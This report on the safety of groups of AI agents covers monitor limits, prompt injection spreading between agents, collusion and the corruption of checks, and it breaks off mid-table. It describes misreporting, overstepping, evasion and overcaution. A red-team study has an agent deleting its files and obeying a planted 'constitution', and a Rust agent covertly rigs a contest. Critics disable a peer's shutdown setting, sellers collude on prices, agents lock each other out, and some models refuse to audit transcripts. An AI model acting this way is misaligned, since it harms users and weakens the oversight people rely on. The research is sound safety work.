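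A false-positive rate of 0.4% would produce about 40,000 false alarms in ten million transcripts, but OpenAI had only about 1,000 moderate alerts in tens of millions. Its monitor may be much more precise, or its threshold for a moderate alert may be much higher. A higher threshold would give people less to read, but the monitor would probably miss more.

### What a monitor needs

A monitor can only judge what it receives. The 0.1% of OpenAI's coding traffic outside its monitoring in March came mainly from unusual or local set-ups, which are not necessarily the safest. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The monitor wasn't running at the time. Even a complete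 transcript of one subagent can omit the user's original request, which is why auto mode also checks handoffs.

Many monitors also need the agent to write down its reasoning in a form they can follow. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025) called reading this reasoning a promising but imperfect way to catch an intention to misbehave, and one that developers could easily lose. They could lose it through training, because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to hide the bad parts. OpenAI tries to avoid grading its models' reasoning during training, but found that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several models. It saw no clear loss of monitorability in those cases.

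Ordinary progress may also weaken this kind of monitoring. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a study by OpenAI, found that models with better basic training can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Training by trial and error, or on text produced by other models, can also give a model more control over what its reasoning shows. OpenAI's researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent.

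The monitoring model must also be able to understand what the agent is doing, and must not refuse to review it. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 both refused to audit Hall and Thompson's transcripts, though they might have complied with different instructions. METR, which used AI agents to help investigate the Hugging Face break-in, found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. The most capable monitor available may also be the same model as the agent, with the same blind spots.

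AISI has been tracking several of these conditions by testing models before their release. Its *Technical primer* (2026) notes that many monitoring methods are new and that researchers understand their limits poorly. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI's summary, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), gives the same overall assessment.

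According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Newer models are also better at leaving particular things out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over very long texts. AISI gives no figures for how often they do it in normal use. It still considers monitors useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

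## How do false reports and planted instructions spread between agents?

A monitor looks for dangerous actions, and a false report usually isn't one. In the invoicing example, the researcher reported that the software stamps every invoice with London time. Suppose only invoices from the mobile app actually have this fault. The coder then changes the date handling for all invoices, the tester confirms that all the dates have changed, and the evaluator gives a good grade because the fix matches the diagnosis. No agent does anything a monitor would block, but customers whose invoices were correct now get wrong ones.

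### Information and instructions in the same text

A language model receives its whole prompt as one sequence of tokens. The harness can label which parts come from the user and which from a tool, and developers can train models to respect those labels, but nothing in the model guarantees that it will respect them. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues therefore argue in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) that prompt injection is a structural feature of these systems rather than a fixable bug.

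An agent can't ignore every instruction in messages from other agents, because orchestrators assign work through those messages. Even a plain statement can act as an instruction. If a research agent writes that a complete fix must cover old invoices, a coding agent may not only take this as information about the task but also start changing old invoices.

Summaries make faults harder to notice because they leave out the evidence. They also hide where a planted instruction came from, because the orchestrator reads it in the researcher's words. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) describes AgentAsk, which sorts handoff errors into four kinds. Roughly, these are missing data, references that shift in meaning, corrupted content, and tasks that the receiving agent can't do.

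An error saved in a shared memory file remains after the conversation that produced it ends, and any agent that reads the file later may treat the error as an established fact.

Retries help when an attempt failed by chance, but not when the next attempt starts from the same false report. Each retry also gives an agent another chance to accept a planted instruction, just as repeated attempts give a dangerous action more chances to get past a monitor.

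Agents also misjudge when to retry. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026), an agent whose browser tool was off reported that it had no web access, although it could have fetched pages another way. When peers accept such a report, no agent tries again. In other runs, agents kept asking a peer for something despite notices that it was unavailable, and some teams got stuck in a loop and never submitted their work.

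### Fifty steps at 99%

A simple model shows how small error rates add up. Suppose a task has 50 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and a single failure ruins the result. The chance that every step succeeds is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

or about 60%. If each step were 99.9% reliable, it would be about 95%.

This model does not include error correction. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) analyses a similar model with a central agent that detects a fixed share of errors. If such an agent caught and fixed 80% of them, each step's failure rate would fall from 1% to 0.2%, and the chance of all 50 steps succeeding would be about 90%.

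Both versions assume that errors are independent and that any uncorrected error is fatal. In practice, many errors are harmless, and one misunderstanding can make several steps fail together. For the same average reliability, clustered errors make flawless runs more common, but the runs that fail contain more errors. A checker that shares the misunderstanding may miss them all.

### Four messages at 30%

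A planted instruction can multiply, because an agent that accepts it may send it to several others. The average number of agents that each affected agent goes on to affect is

messages sent × chance of acceptance

If each affected agent sends a planted instruction to four others, and each recipient has a 0.3 chance of accepting it, each affected agent passes it on to an average of 1.2 others. Each round then affects 20% more agents than the one before. A filter that halves the chance of acceptance lowers the 1.2 to 0.6, and the instruction dies out after reaching an average of 2.5 agents, including the first. But if each agent sent ten messages, the number would be 1.5 even with the filter, and the instruction could keep spreading.

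A figure above one doesn't guarantee an outbreak. At 1.2, an instruction that starts with one agent still has about a 60% chance of dying out by luck.

The spread model treats each agent's acceptance as independent of the others. But copies of the same AI model tend to respond alike, so one instruction may work on nearly all of them and another on none. An attacker can also reword an instruction that failed. The spread model leaves out which agents are connected, although an orchestrator may reach every agent and a worker only the orchestrator. It also leaves out shared memory, which can pass on an instruction long after the first agent has stopped sending it.

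### An outdated notice in six frameworks

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, built a model that includes connections and recovery. In each round, an agent can adopt a false claim from any agent whose output it reads, and an agent that has adopted the claim can drop it again. A claim starts to spread if

β × ρ > δ

Here β is the chance that one message makes its reader adopt the claim, and δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim in a given round. The spectral radius, ρ, measures how densely the agents are connected. For example, ρ is 4 in a group of five agents where each reads all the others.

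When the researchers fitted the model to real groups of agents, δ was between 0 and 0.025. Agents almost never dropped a false claim once they had adopted it, and they could repeat it in every round, so false claims spread much more easily than in the simpler model. With ρ at 4 and δ at 0.025, a claim would spread even if each message had only a 1% chance of convincing its reader.

To test how far an ordinary mistake spreads, the researchers gave the first agent in each of six frameworks a plausible but outdated notice about a data source. In five of the six, including some with a reviewer, every agent ended up relying on the notice. In the two frameworks with an orchestrator, an error that began there reached every agent. The orchestrator contained most errors that began with a worker, which had an infection rate of 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI.

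This test was close to a worst case, because the notice was in the agent's system-level instructions, which models learn to follow. In a separate test, plain false claims that arrived through ordinary channels usually did not affect the final result. More persuasive versions succeeded in over three-quarters of runs in five of the six frameworks, so a claim's wording can matter as much as how the agents are arranged. Software that traced where each claim came from and checked doubtful ones kept false claims out of the final result in at least 89% of runs.

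Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct over time, but their evidence for this is weaker. They counted the rounds of false text that had built up before a correction. The count rose from 1.0 when the correction came at step 2 to 3.9 when it came at step 6. It would be higher for later corrections even if they worked perfectly.

### The lying scout and the decisive fact

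Agents could stop some false reports if they knew whom to believe. Anthropic tested this on Claude models in two experiments published in August 2026.

In one experiment, a listener made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it couldn't observe. It relied on four scripted scouts, each reporting on part of that world. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that affected the decisions. Nobody warned the listener, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so the liar would eventually contradict the honest ones.

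When the scout lied often, Claude Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Newer models generally did better.

In the other experiment, groups of four agents discussed a decision, such as whom to hire, and then voted between two options. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option. The right choice depended on facts that only individual members had, so those members had to share them and the others had to listen. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 episodes, and groups running other models in 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the difficult part was getting the group to use what its members knew.

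Making agents more suspicious in general would help in the first experiment, because the listener would discount the liar sooner, but it would hurt in the second, because the group would be even less willing to believe a member whose fact nobody else could confirm. Making agents more trusting would have the opposite effects.

The two cases differ in the kind of disagreement. The honest scouts contradict the liar about the same facts, while the other group members merely lack the decisive fact. An agent could therefore distrust sources that others contradict but stay open to sources that add something new. This wouldn't stop a liar who invents facts that nobody else can see, so the agent would still have to check the original source for important claims. Mythos 5 did well in both experiments, which suggests that a model can improve at one without getting worse at the other.

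Anthropic found that all its models understood in the abstract that sources have their own incentives and that agreement among them isn't proof, but often failed to act on this unless prompted to.

### "Agents of Chaos"

Shapira and colleagues studied a small group of agents that dealt with many people and with one another. The agents ran on the models Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and in February 2026 twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break them. The agents had email accounts, lasting memory and their own virtual machines, and they shared channels on the chat service Discord. They could run any command and rewrite their own instructions. Their harness, OpenClaw, is meant for a single user, and its security recommendations warn against this kind of set-up.

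One researcher posed as the owner of an agent called Ash. Ash spotted the false identity in the channel where it had already refused the researcher's requests. But in a new private channel, Ash had no record of those refusals and trusted the displayed identity. It then deleted its own memory and configuration files and reassigned administrative access.

Another researcher persuaded Ash to adopt a "constitution", a document of rules that the researcher could still edit, and later added harmful instructions to it. Ash refused about half the time, but the researcher kept rewording the instructions until it complied. Ash removed people from the Discord server and tried to get other agents to shut down. It also sent the constitution to a second agent without being asked. This gave the researcher a possible way to influence that agent too, though the case does not establish that the second agent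 obeyed the rules.

Useful knowledge spread in the same way. An agent called Doug taught another, Mira, how to download research papers, and warned it that one researcher's requests looked like manipulation. Mira said it would refuse such requests in future. But the researchers did not find the new policy in Mira's memory files, so the warning may have had no effect after the conversation ended.

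A single agent could have produced many of the failures:

| What happened | Could one agent alone have done it? |
|---|---|
| Ash accepted a false owner | Yes |
| Agents gave private emails to strangers | Yes |
| Ash reported that it had deleted a secret, which was still in the mailbox | Yes |
| Ash followed the planted constitution | Yes |
| Ash passed the constitution to another agent | No |
| Two agents kept replying to each other for about an hour | No |
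| Two agents treated each other's agreement as confirmation | No |

In the last case, Doug and Mira received an email claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts. They correctly rejected the claim, but they checked it by asking the Discord account that the impostor supposedly controlled, and each took the other's agreement as further evidence. A single agent could have made the same circular check, but it would not have had a peer to make it more confident.

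In another case, an agent called Flux was talking with Ash when it mistook its own earlier messages for those of a twin and posted its source code to compare the two. Shapira and colleagues regard this as a failure unique to communication between agents, but an agent alone in a chat channel could conceivably make the same mistake.

Much of the direct damage came from failures that needed only one agent, but those failures matter more in a group. If Ash reports that it has deleted a secret, other agents may act on that report. Because the researchers were looking for such failures, the study shows that they can happen but not how often they do. The researchers also recorded successes, including an agent that refused every attempt to make it broadcast a malicious message to other agents.

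### Which arrangements contain errors?

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAST, a taxonomy of 14 failure modes that much of the later research builds on. The modes fall into three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and weak verification of the work. The researchers developed MAST by studying 150 transcripts closely with human experts, whose labels agreed well (κ = 0.88). They then used a model to label more than 1,600 transcripts from seven frameworks. The transcripts came from models of the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation, so the mix of failures may be different today. MAST classifies failures but doesn't measure how far an error spreads.

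Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four group arrangements and tried to measure how errors spread between agents. They used transcripts to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, and called this figure "error amplification."

| Arrangement | Error amplification | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Independent agents, results pooled | 17.2 | 37.0% |
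| Agents that message each other | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Agents under an orchestrator | 4.4 | 46.3% |
| Orchestrator plus direct messages | 5.1 | 45.2% |

Kim and colleagues put the failure rate of independent agents at about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of the single agent, and the success rates in the table imply 1.0 to 1.2 times. The figure of 17.2 can't be a ratio of failure rates, because the single agent already failed 53.4% of tasks, and even a system that failed every task would fail only 1.9 times as often. Once the researchers accounted for other measures of coordination, error amplification by itself did not significantly predict success.

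In the study, factual errors fell by 22.7% on average in the three arrangements where agents could check one another, and rose by 4.6% with independent agents, whose results the system pooled without comparing them. An orchestrator was especially good at keeping agents from forgetting earlier information, which happened in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% at baseline. When agents under an orchestrator could also message one another directly, coordination failures rose from 1.8% to 12.4%. Checking seems to reduce errors, but the extra communication cancels much of the benefit when the computing budget is fixed.

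Agents that check each other's work can also remove a correct answer. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which peer criticism suppressed a correct minority view. In another case, the later stages of a pipeline turned thin evidence into a confident forecast because none of them checked it. These are individual cases, but they are consistent with Anthropic's group experiment and with Xie and colleagues' finding that reviewers didn't always stop an error.

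The newest evidence suggests that better models have not solved the problem. Shekkizhar and colleagues examined more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations, using models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents sometimes redid a peer's calculation, but the researchers found no case of an agent checking a peer's factual claim against a source. Lead agents also reported documents as "not provided" when a peer they had never contacted had them.

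Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that such a group is only as reliable as its least reliable member unless the protocol itself does the checking. The fifty-step model suggests that the group can be even less reliable than that, because errors from several members add up.

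## Can well-behaved agents form a badly behaved group?

A group of agents can go wrong even when every report is true and nobody has planted an instruction. In the invoicing example, the coder could fix the dates and the tester could confirm the fix, but customers could still get late-payment fees they don't owe. This could happen because nobody was assigned to check what else depends on the invoice date.

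Developers mostly train and test models one at a time. Several studies from 2026 argue that such tests don't establish how agents will behave together. The agents in these studies are well behaved only in the sense that they perform acceptably on similar tasks when working alone. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that none of the studies it reviews shows that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted, meaning that they fully shared the intended goals and values.

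### One agent, or a manager and eight coders

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested the claim in *Aligning AI Teams* by giving the same job to a single agent and to a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running the same Claude model. No team member had a hostile role or a goal of its own.

The job was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so it had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Discharging the other 73 cost $500 each:

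(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) ÷ 100 = $1,445

The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost, and the teams put less weight on safety. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

The models ranked differently on a second job, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A company could not have predicted a team's result on either job from how the same model behaved alone, or from how a team of that model did on the other job.

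The transcripts suggest a cause that psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished sepsis software on real data, less likely to notice that it harmed patients and, when they did notice, less likely to fix it. Each coder tended to stay within its own part of the job. When the researchers accounted for these three behaviours, the single agent's average advantage fell from 24 points to 4. Diffusion of responsibility explained the news results less well, and consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

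The gap also depends on the model. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found large gaps with Opus 4.1 on 12 tasks, most of them business proposals. Some agents raised ethical concerns by email, but the other agents ignored them and then left them out of later emails. With Opus 4.5, the gap nearly disappeared in two of the three settings, and it was mostly absent in two GPT models.

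Training agents as a group doesn't have to make them behave worse. The model in *Avalon-M1* (2026) learned from rewards for the whole group's performance. In safety tests, none of its agents joined a cyberattack, and at least 99% of those in an engineer's role refused to sign a doctored safety report. But the wrongdoing in those tests was obvious, and refusing it is easier than catching a problem that no agent is responsible for noticing.

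A group can fail for reasons other than dividing up the work. Similar agents may make the same choice at once, agents may have conflicting goals, or repeated dealings may reward them for colluding. Anthropic's August 2026 study includes an experiment on each.

### 2.4 million requests for 117 jobs

In one experiment, agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Asking often is a sensible way for one agent to get a slot, but it ruins the system when every agent does it.

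Anthropic saw the same conformity in harmless cases. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 gave their code branch the same name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

Testing one agent would not show how likely a group is to overload a system. Suppose a system can cope with five floods at once, and each of 30 agents has a 5% chance of flooding it. If the agents decide independently, the chance that six or more flood it is about 0.3%. If they are such close copies that they all decide alike, the chance is 5%, about 15 times higher. A test of one agent would show a 5% risk in both cases.

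Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on rules, but notes that this depends on the agents' instructions and on how cooperative the model is. Ordinary software that limits how often each agent can make requests would depend on neither. The published figures come from a single run, so they show how badly the queue can fail but not how often it does.

### Three agents, three languages

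In the migration experiment, three agents running the same model shared one Python program, and each had to convert it into a different language. None knew about the others at first, and at most one could succeed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours with each model.

Whichever model they ran, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked one another out, shut down one another's programs, disguised some of their own, and became more aggressive as the conflict went on. An episode could end with one agent shutting out the other two, with two agents giving up, or with all three accepting a truce. It could also end without a settlement.

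In total, 98% of episodes with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, while most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models were settled within two hours, but dozens with the two older models remained unresolved.

In some episodes with the Mythos models, one agent first won by force, then reversed what it had done and made a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating, and that they can take forceful action faster.

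Even when agents reach a truce, users may not get what they asked for. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to a performance contest between the languages. In one, the agent assigned to Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be seen doing so. The other two agents lost and gave up their assignments, so two of the three users' requests were dropped under an agreement that no user had approved.

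In many other truces, the agents cleaned up the damage, explained the conflict and asked a person to step in. That is much better, because only the users or their managers can decide which language the company should use. The 98% figure includes both kinds of truce, so it doesn't measure how often the agents respected their users' wishes.

### Collusion without a private channel

In Anthropic's pricing game, three to eight agents competed as sellers. All paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board.

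Matching prices alone are weak evidence of collusion, because competing sellers with the same costs can also end up charging the same price. To suggest collusion, the price also has to stay above the competitive level. Lee (2026) measured this in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, using a simulated market with four sellers, no communication and 200 rounds.

In that market, the competitive price is 1.33 and gives each seller a profit of 0.08 per round. If all four charge 2.05, the price that maximises their joint profit, each earns 0.20. A seller that undercuts the others by charging 1.50 earns 0.34, but only until they respond. If they respond by competing, it gains 0.14 once but loses 0.12 in every later round, so it is worse off overall by the second of those rounds. Keeping prices high can therefore be more profitable over many rounds, even though undercutting would be more profitable in a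 single round.

Four copies of a Claude model captured 79% of the extra profit available from full collusion, and four copies of a Gemini model captured 72%. These agents didn't reliably punish undercutting. After round 30, they lowered their own price in response to a new undercut only about one time in five. Prices seem to have stayed high largely because the agents stopped changing them. Lee used each company's cheapest model with reasoning at its lowest setting, so stronger models may behave differently.

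### Do agents follow proxy goals?

In *A Sober Look at Agentic Misalignment in Automated Workflows*, Ye, Yuan and colleagues (2026) look for the cause of group failures in the roles an orchestrator assigns. They argue that agents often pursue a proxy goal, a generic idea of being useful, instead of the goal their role requires. An agent assigned as a strict checker might then behave much like the agent it is supposed to check.

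Their theorem treats each agent as inferring what its role demands from its training and from what it reads. If two roles start from similar expectations and receive similar evidence, the agents' beliefs stay close, and the chance that they act differently is at most some small number δ. If the roles call for different actions, then

chance that at least one agent acts wrongly ≥ 1 − δ

If δ were 0.1, at least one of the two would be wrong 90% of the time. But the theorem doesn't show that δ is small for real agents. Its last step also needs care, because two agents with nearly the same beliefs can still act differently when the choice is close.

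The experiments used five older models, including Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o, on six sets of problems in coding, data analysis, science and mathematics. The group scored higher than a single agent in 22 of the 30 combinations of model and problem set, although it took 12 to 13 times as long. A small separate model, trained to find the faulty step and suggest a correction, raised the group's score in 26 of the 30. Having the group's own model review the work helped less reliably, partly because that model often rated failed attempts highly.

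These results support using a different model as the reviewer. They are weak evidence for proxy goals, because good feedback would help whether an error came from a misunderstood role or an ordinary mistake. And because they measure accuracy, they can't show that a group following proxy goals does more harm.

### Orchestrators that workers don't know about

*Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026) tested whether it matters that workers know who is directing them. The study ran 365 trials, each with five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents. Some groups had a visible leader, some had no leader, and some had a hidden orchestrator whose edits reached the workers as policy updates. Half the conditions added long ethical instructions. In one task, an automated facility manager made increasingly abusive demands on the group. In another, the group reviewed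 a software specification, usually with three planted errors.

With the ethical instructions in place, groups with a hidden orchestrator scored almost one standard deviation higher on "dissociation" than groups with a visible leader. That sounds like a clinical finding, but the score is based on counts:

dissociation = share of private notes + protective words − sexual words

Each count is first put on a common scale. The score may reflect a change in how the agents wrote, but nobody has shown that it measures an internal state.

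The effect was largest in the orchestrators, where private notes made up 44% of actions, compared with 11% for their workers. But the hidden orchestrator's instructions said that members could not directly see its statements, which is a good reason to say less in public. Fukui found this effect afterwards, while exploring the data. The study was registered a day after data collection for this task ended, but before the analysis began.

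In the software review, every group found at least one planted error, whatever its structure. Fukui concludes that tests of output miss the internal damage. A simpler explanation is that hiding the orchestrator didn't affect the work. The scoring can't distinguish between these explanations because it relied on keywords, and all 60 reviews of specifications without planted errors also contained some of them. The study shows that one model writes differently when its role is hidden, but not that hidden orchestrators make a system less safe.

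### Are the experiments contrived?

Critics can fairly say that researchers built these failures into their experiments. *AI Agent Trust & Governance* (2026), a commentary on the migration experiment, points out that the researchers deliberately assigned conflicting tasks and gave the agents full control of the system. It argues that these two conditions rarely occur together in normal use, so the experiment is closer to a stress test. The sepsis software likewise had two targets that it could not both meet.

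Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* describes a simulated company in which five agents with separate roles left a false billing record after an outage, while a single agent in the same scenario did not. It is unusually open about several earlier versions that failed to produce this effect. The agents were careful when the scenario looked like an invitation to lie, and several attempts failed because every role could read a shared document. Trying different versions until one produces a failure shows that the failure is possible, but gives little evidence of how common it is.

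The best reply comes from real deployments. Anthropic designed the migration experiment after observing a behaviour in actual use, though it doesn't describe the case or say how often the behaviour occurs. The conditions are also fairly ordinary, since two engineers can easily give their agents contradictory tasks in the same codebase, and many agents have broader permissions than they need. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that in 2026, agents that organised themselves at OpenAI used exploits that other agents had shared. It gives no evidence that any of them tried to report or stop the group.

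The objection about identical copies is weaker for a single company than for a whole market, because an orchestrator often starts several subagents on the same model. Anthropic acknowledges that agents from different companies will vary more, since they have different histories and won't all be Claude.

### What mixed groups would change

Lee tested mixed markets as well as uniform ones, with 20 runs of each. These are some of the results:

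| Sellers | Share of the extra profit from full collusion | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 |
| Two Claude, two Gemini | 92% | 2.08 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 |

The GPT sellers made little profit because their prices drifted above the most profitable level, so their customers paid more than they would have under successful collusion. Mixing Claude and Gemini produced more collusion than either model alone, while the market with one of each model came close to competitive profits. Overall, the difference between mixed and uniform markets was small enough to be due to chance. No particular mixture had a statistically significant effect after correcting for testing seven of them, so it is uncertain which combinations help.

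The agents' goals and information may matter more than who made them. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran markets with agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. Two sellers pursuing long-run profit charged 22% more than the competitive price. The markup fell to 10% when one of them pursued short-run profit, and to 7% when one had less data on its rival's past prices. It was still 21% when a larger model was paired with a smaller one, because the smaller one followed the larger one's lead.

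In the job queue, mixing different models would probably make the agents' choices more varied, although the models might still all ask often if that is a sensible strategy. Mixing models would not remove the conflict in the migration experiment, because the agents' assignments caused it. It could make a truce easier or harder to reach, but Anthropic tested only groups of the same model.

### A bad arrangement or one bad member?

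In all these experiments on queues, prices and migration, the fault was in how the agents were arranged, so replacing any one agent with another copy would have changed nothing. A group can also fail because of one or a few bad members, which requires a different remedy.

*Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) studied the second kind of failure in groups of monitors that decide whether to escalate or dismiss security alerts. Adding a minority that always argued for the same decision shifted the decisions of the whole group. Two alerts that a lone monitor judged almost identically could have very different outcomes in a group. Letting the monitors read one another's reasoning weakened the minority's influence but did not reliably stop it.

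The results fit a model in which the minority exerts constant pressure on the group without pushing it into a new, self-sustaining state. If that model is right, removing the minority should let the group's decisions recover.

A group can behave badly both because some of its members do and because of how its members work together. Shen and colleagues varied how many members of a consulting team had instructions to ignore ethics, and proposals became more ethical as the share of these members fell. But teams with no such members had already produced less ethical proposals than a single agent did, so removing the bad members would have solved only part of the problem.

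To fix a bad arrangement, someone has to change the rules or the division of work. The queue needs a limit on requests, and the migration needs a person to settle the conflicting assignments before the agents start. For the sepsis software, Srinivasan and colleagues found that reviews by other agents and a group chat did not reliably fix the problem. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a safety specification and for one coder to be responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change any part of it. This remedy depends on that coder behaving well, because it gives one agent a great deal of authority.

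## How could one misbehaving agent corrupt the checks on all of them?

Making one coding agent responsible for the safety of a whole system works only if something, usually another agent, catches it when it goes wrong. In many systems, however, agents can influence the checks on their own work, and a check that one agent has weakened may also miss the faults of others.

### The argument

A check is independent of an agent only if the agent cannot shape any of these:

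- what the check reads
- who performs it
- which model it runs on
- its settings and records

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes governing groups of agents through a similar list: who can act, what others can observe, what an agent loses by taking each action, and how evidence is recorded and reviewed.

No check can literally meet the requirement about reading, because every check has to look at something the agent did. But a check can be more independent if it doesn't rely on the agent's own account of what it did. Auto mode's classifier reads an agent's tool calls but not its prose, so the agent can't argue its case. Likewise, the invoicing company's evaluator is more independent if it runs the tests itself than if it reads the coder's report that they passed.

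The argument then goes as follows:

1. A check restrains an agent only to the extent that the agent can't influence the check.
2. In many systems, agents can influence at least one of the four things listed above.
3. A fault in one agent can therefore weaken a check.
4. The same check often covers other agents, so their faults also become more likely to pass.
5. Some of the faults that pass weaken further checks.

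There is good evidence that agents can influence the checks on them. In the peer-preservation experiments, critics assigned to grade a peer sometimes disabled the setting that would have shut that peer down. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* could rewrite their own instructions. An agent can also do this kind of damage without bad intentions. For example, the invoicing coder could delete a log file that looks unused, not realizing that the monitor reads it.

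The last step is the weakest because the process continues only if a fault changes something a check depends on, such as the router's records, a shared memory file or the monitor's own code. Most faults probably don't. For example, an invoice with the wrong date harms a customer but leaves the checks unchanged. So one bad agent might weaken a check or two without causing a larger failure.

### Which agent reaches the most checks?

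The invoicing system has four checks: the monitor, the evaluator, the engineer who approves the release, and the router, which can keep work away from agents with poor records. Suppose the orchestrator also describes each job to the router and gives the evaluator the material to grade.

| Agent | Router | Monitor | Evaluator | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Indirectly | Indirectly | Indirectly | Indirectly |
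| Coder | Indirectly, through its grades | Directly, through its transcript | Directly, through the change it submits | Indirectly, through the orchestrator's summary |
| Evaluator | Directly, through the records | Not at all | It is the check | Indirectly, through the orchestrator's summary |
| Orchestrator | Directly, by describing the job | Directly, by writing the coder's instructions | Directly, by supplying the material | Directly, by writing the summary |

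The orchestrator can directly influence all four checks, more than any other agent can. Its influence on the monitor is the easiest to overlook. A monitor that reads only the coder's transcript may take the orchestrator's instruction as authorisation.

The researcher has no direct link to any check, but the orchestrator bases the coder's task on the researcher's one-paragraph report. If that report is wrong or repeats an instruction planted in a web page, the error can reach every check through the orchestrator, even if the orchestrator is working properly.

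In this system, the router chooses which agents do the work but has no influence over the other checks. That would change if the company also used it to pick the grading and monitoring models, a natural way to save money. A router with bad records could then assign a weak model to check all the agents.

### A bad coder, a bad evaluator and a bad orchestrator

The number of checks an agent reaches is only part of the danger. It also matters how many other agents those checks cover.

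Suppose the company has ten coders, and each produces ten faulty changes a month. The evaluator misses 20% of these changes, and the engineer approves half of the ones it misses. The company then releases 100 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 10 faulty changes a month.

| What goes wrong | Faulty changes released |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 10 |
| One coder's faults always get past the evaluator | 14 |
| The evaluator passes everything | 50 |
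| The orchestrator misleads both the evaluator and the engineer about every change | 100 |

These are worst cases with invented numbers, but the order would be the same under most assumptions. The bad coder helps only its own work. The bad evaluator removes a check on all ten coders. The figure of 50 may be too low, because an engineer who sees a high grade will probably read less carefully. The bad orchestrator controls what reaches both remaining checks.

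If the evaluator consistently overrates one coder, the damage can also build up over time, because the router sends that coder more work and the evaluator overrates that work too. The eight-point error discussed earlier would be enough to start this, even without bad intent.

Recovery also depends on which agent misbehaved. If it was a coder, the company has to replace it, review its changes and correct its record. If it was the evaluator, the company has to replace it and regrade the work of all ten coders, because the router will otherwise keep using the old grades. If it was the orchestrator, the company also can't rely on the summaries its engineers read, so it may need to read the original transcripts to find out what happened.

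### When two checks miss the same case

Two checks can also fail together without any agent influencing either of them. Suppose that each check misses a share *p* of dangerous actions, and that *r* is the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

The first term is the share that both would miss by coincidence if their errors were independent. The most they could miss together is *p*, which happens when they miss exactly the same cases. The difference between these two figures is p − p², or p × (1 − p), and *r* is the fraction of that difference that actually occurs. If each check misses 10%:

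| Correlation | Both checks miss | Second check misses when the first has missed |
|---|---|---|
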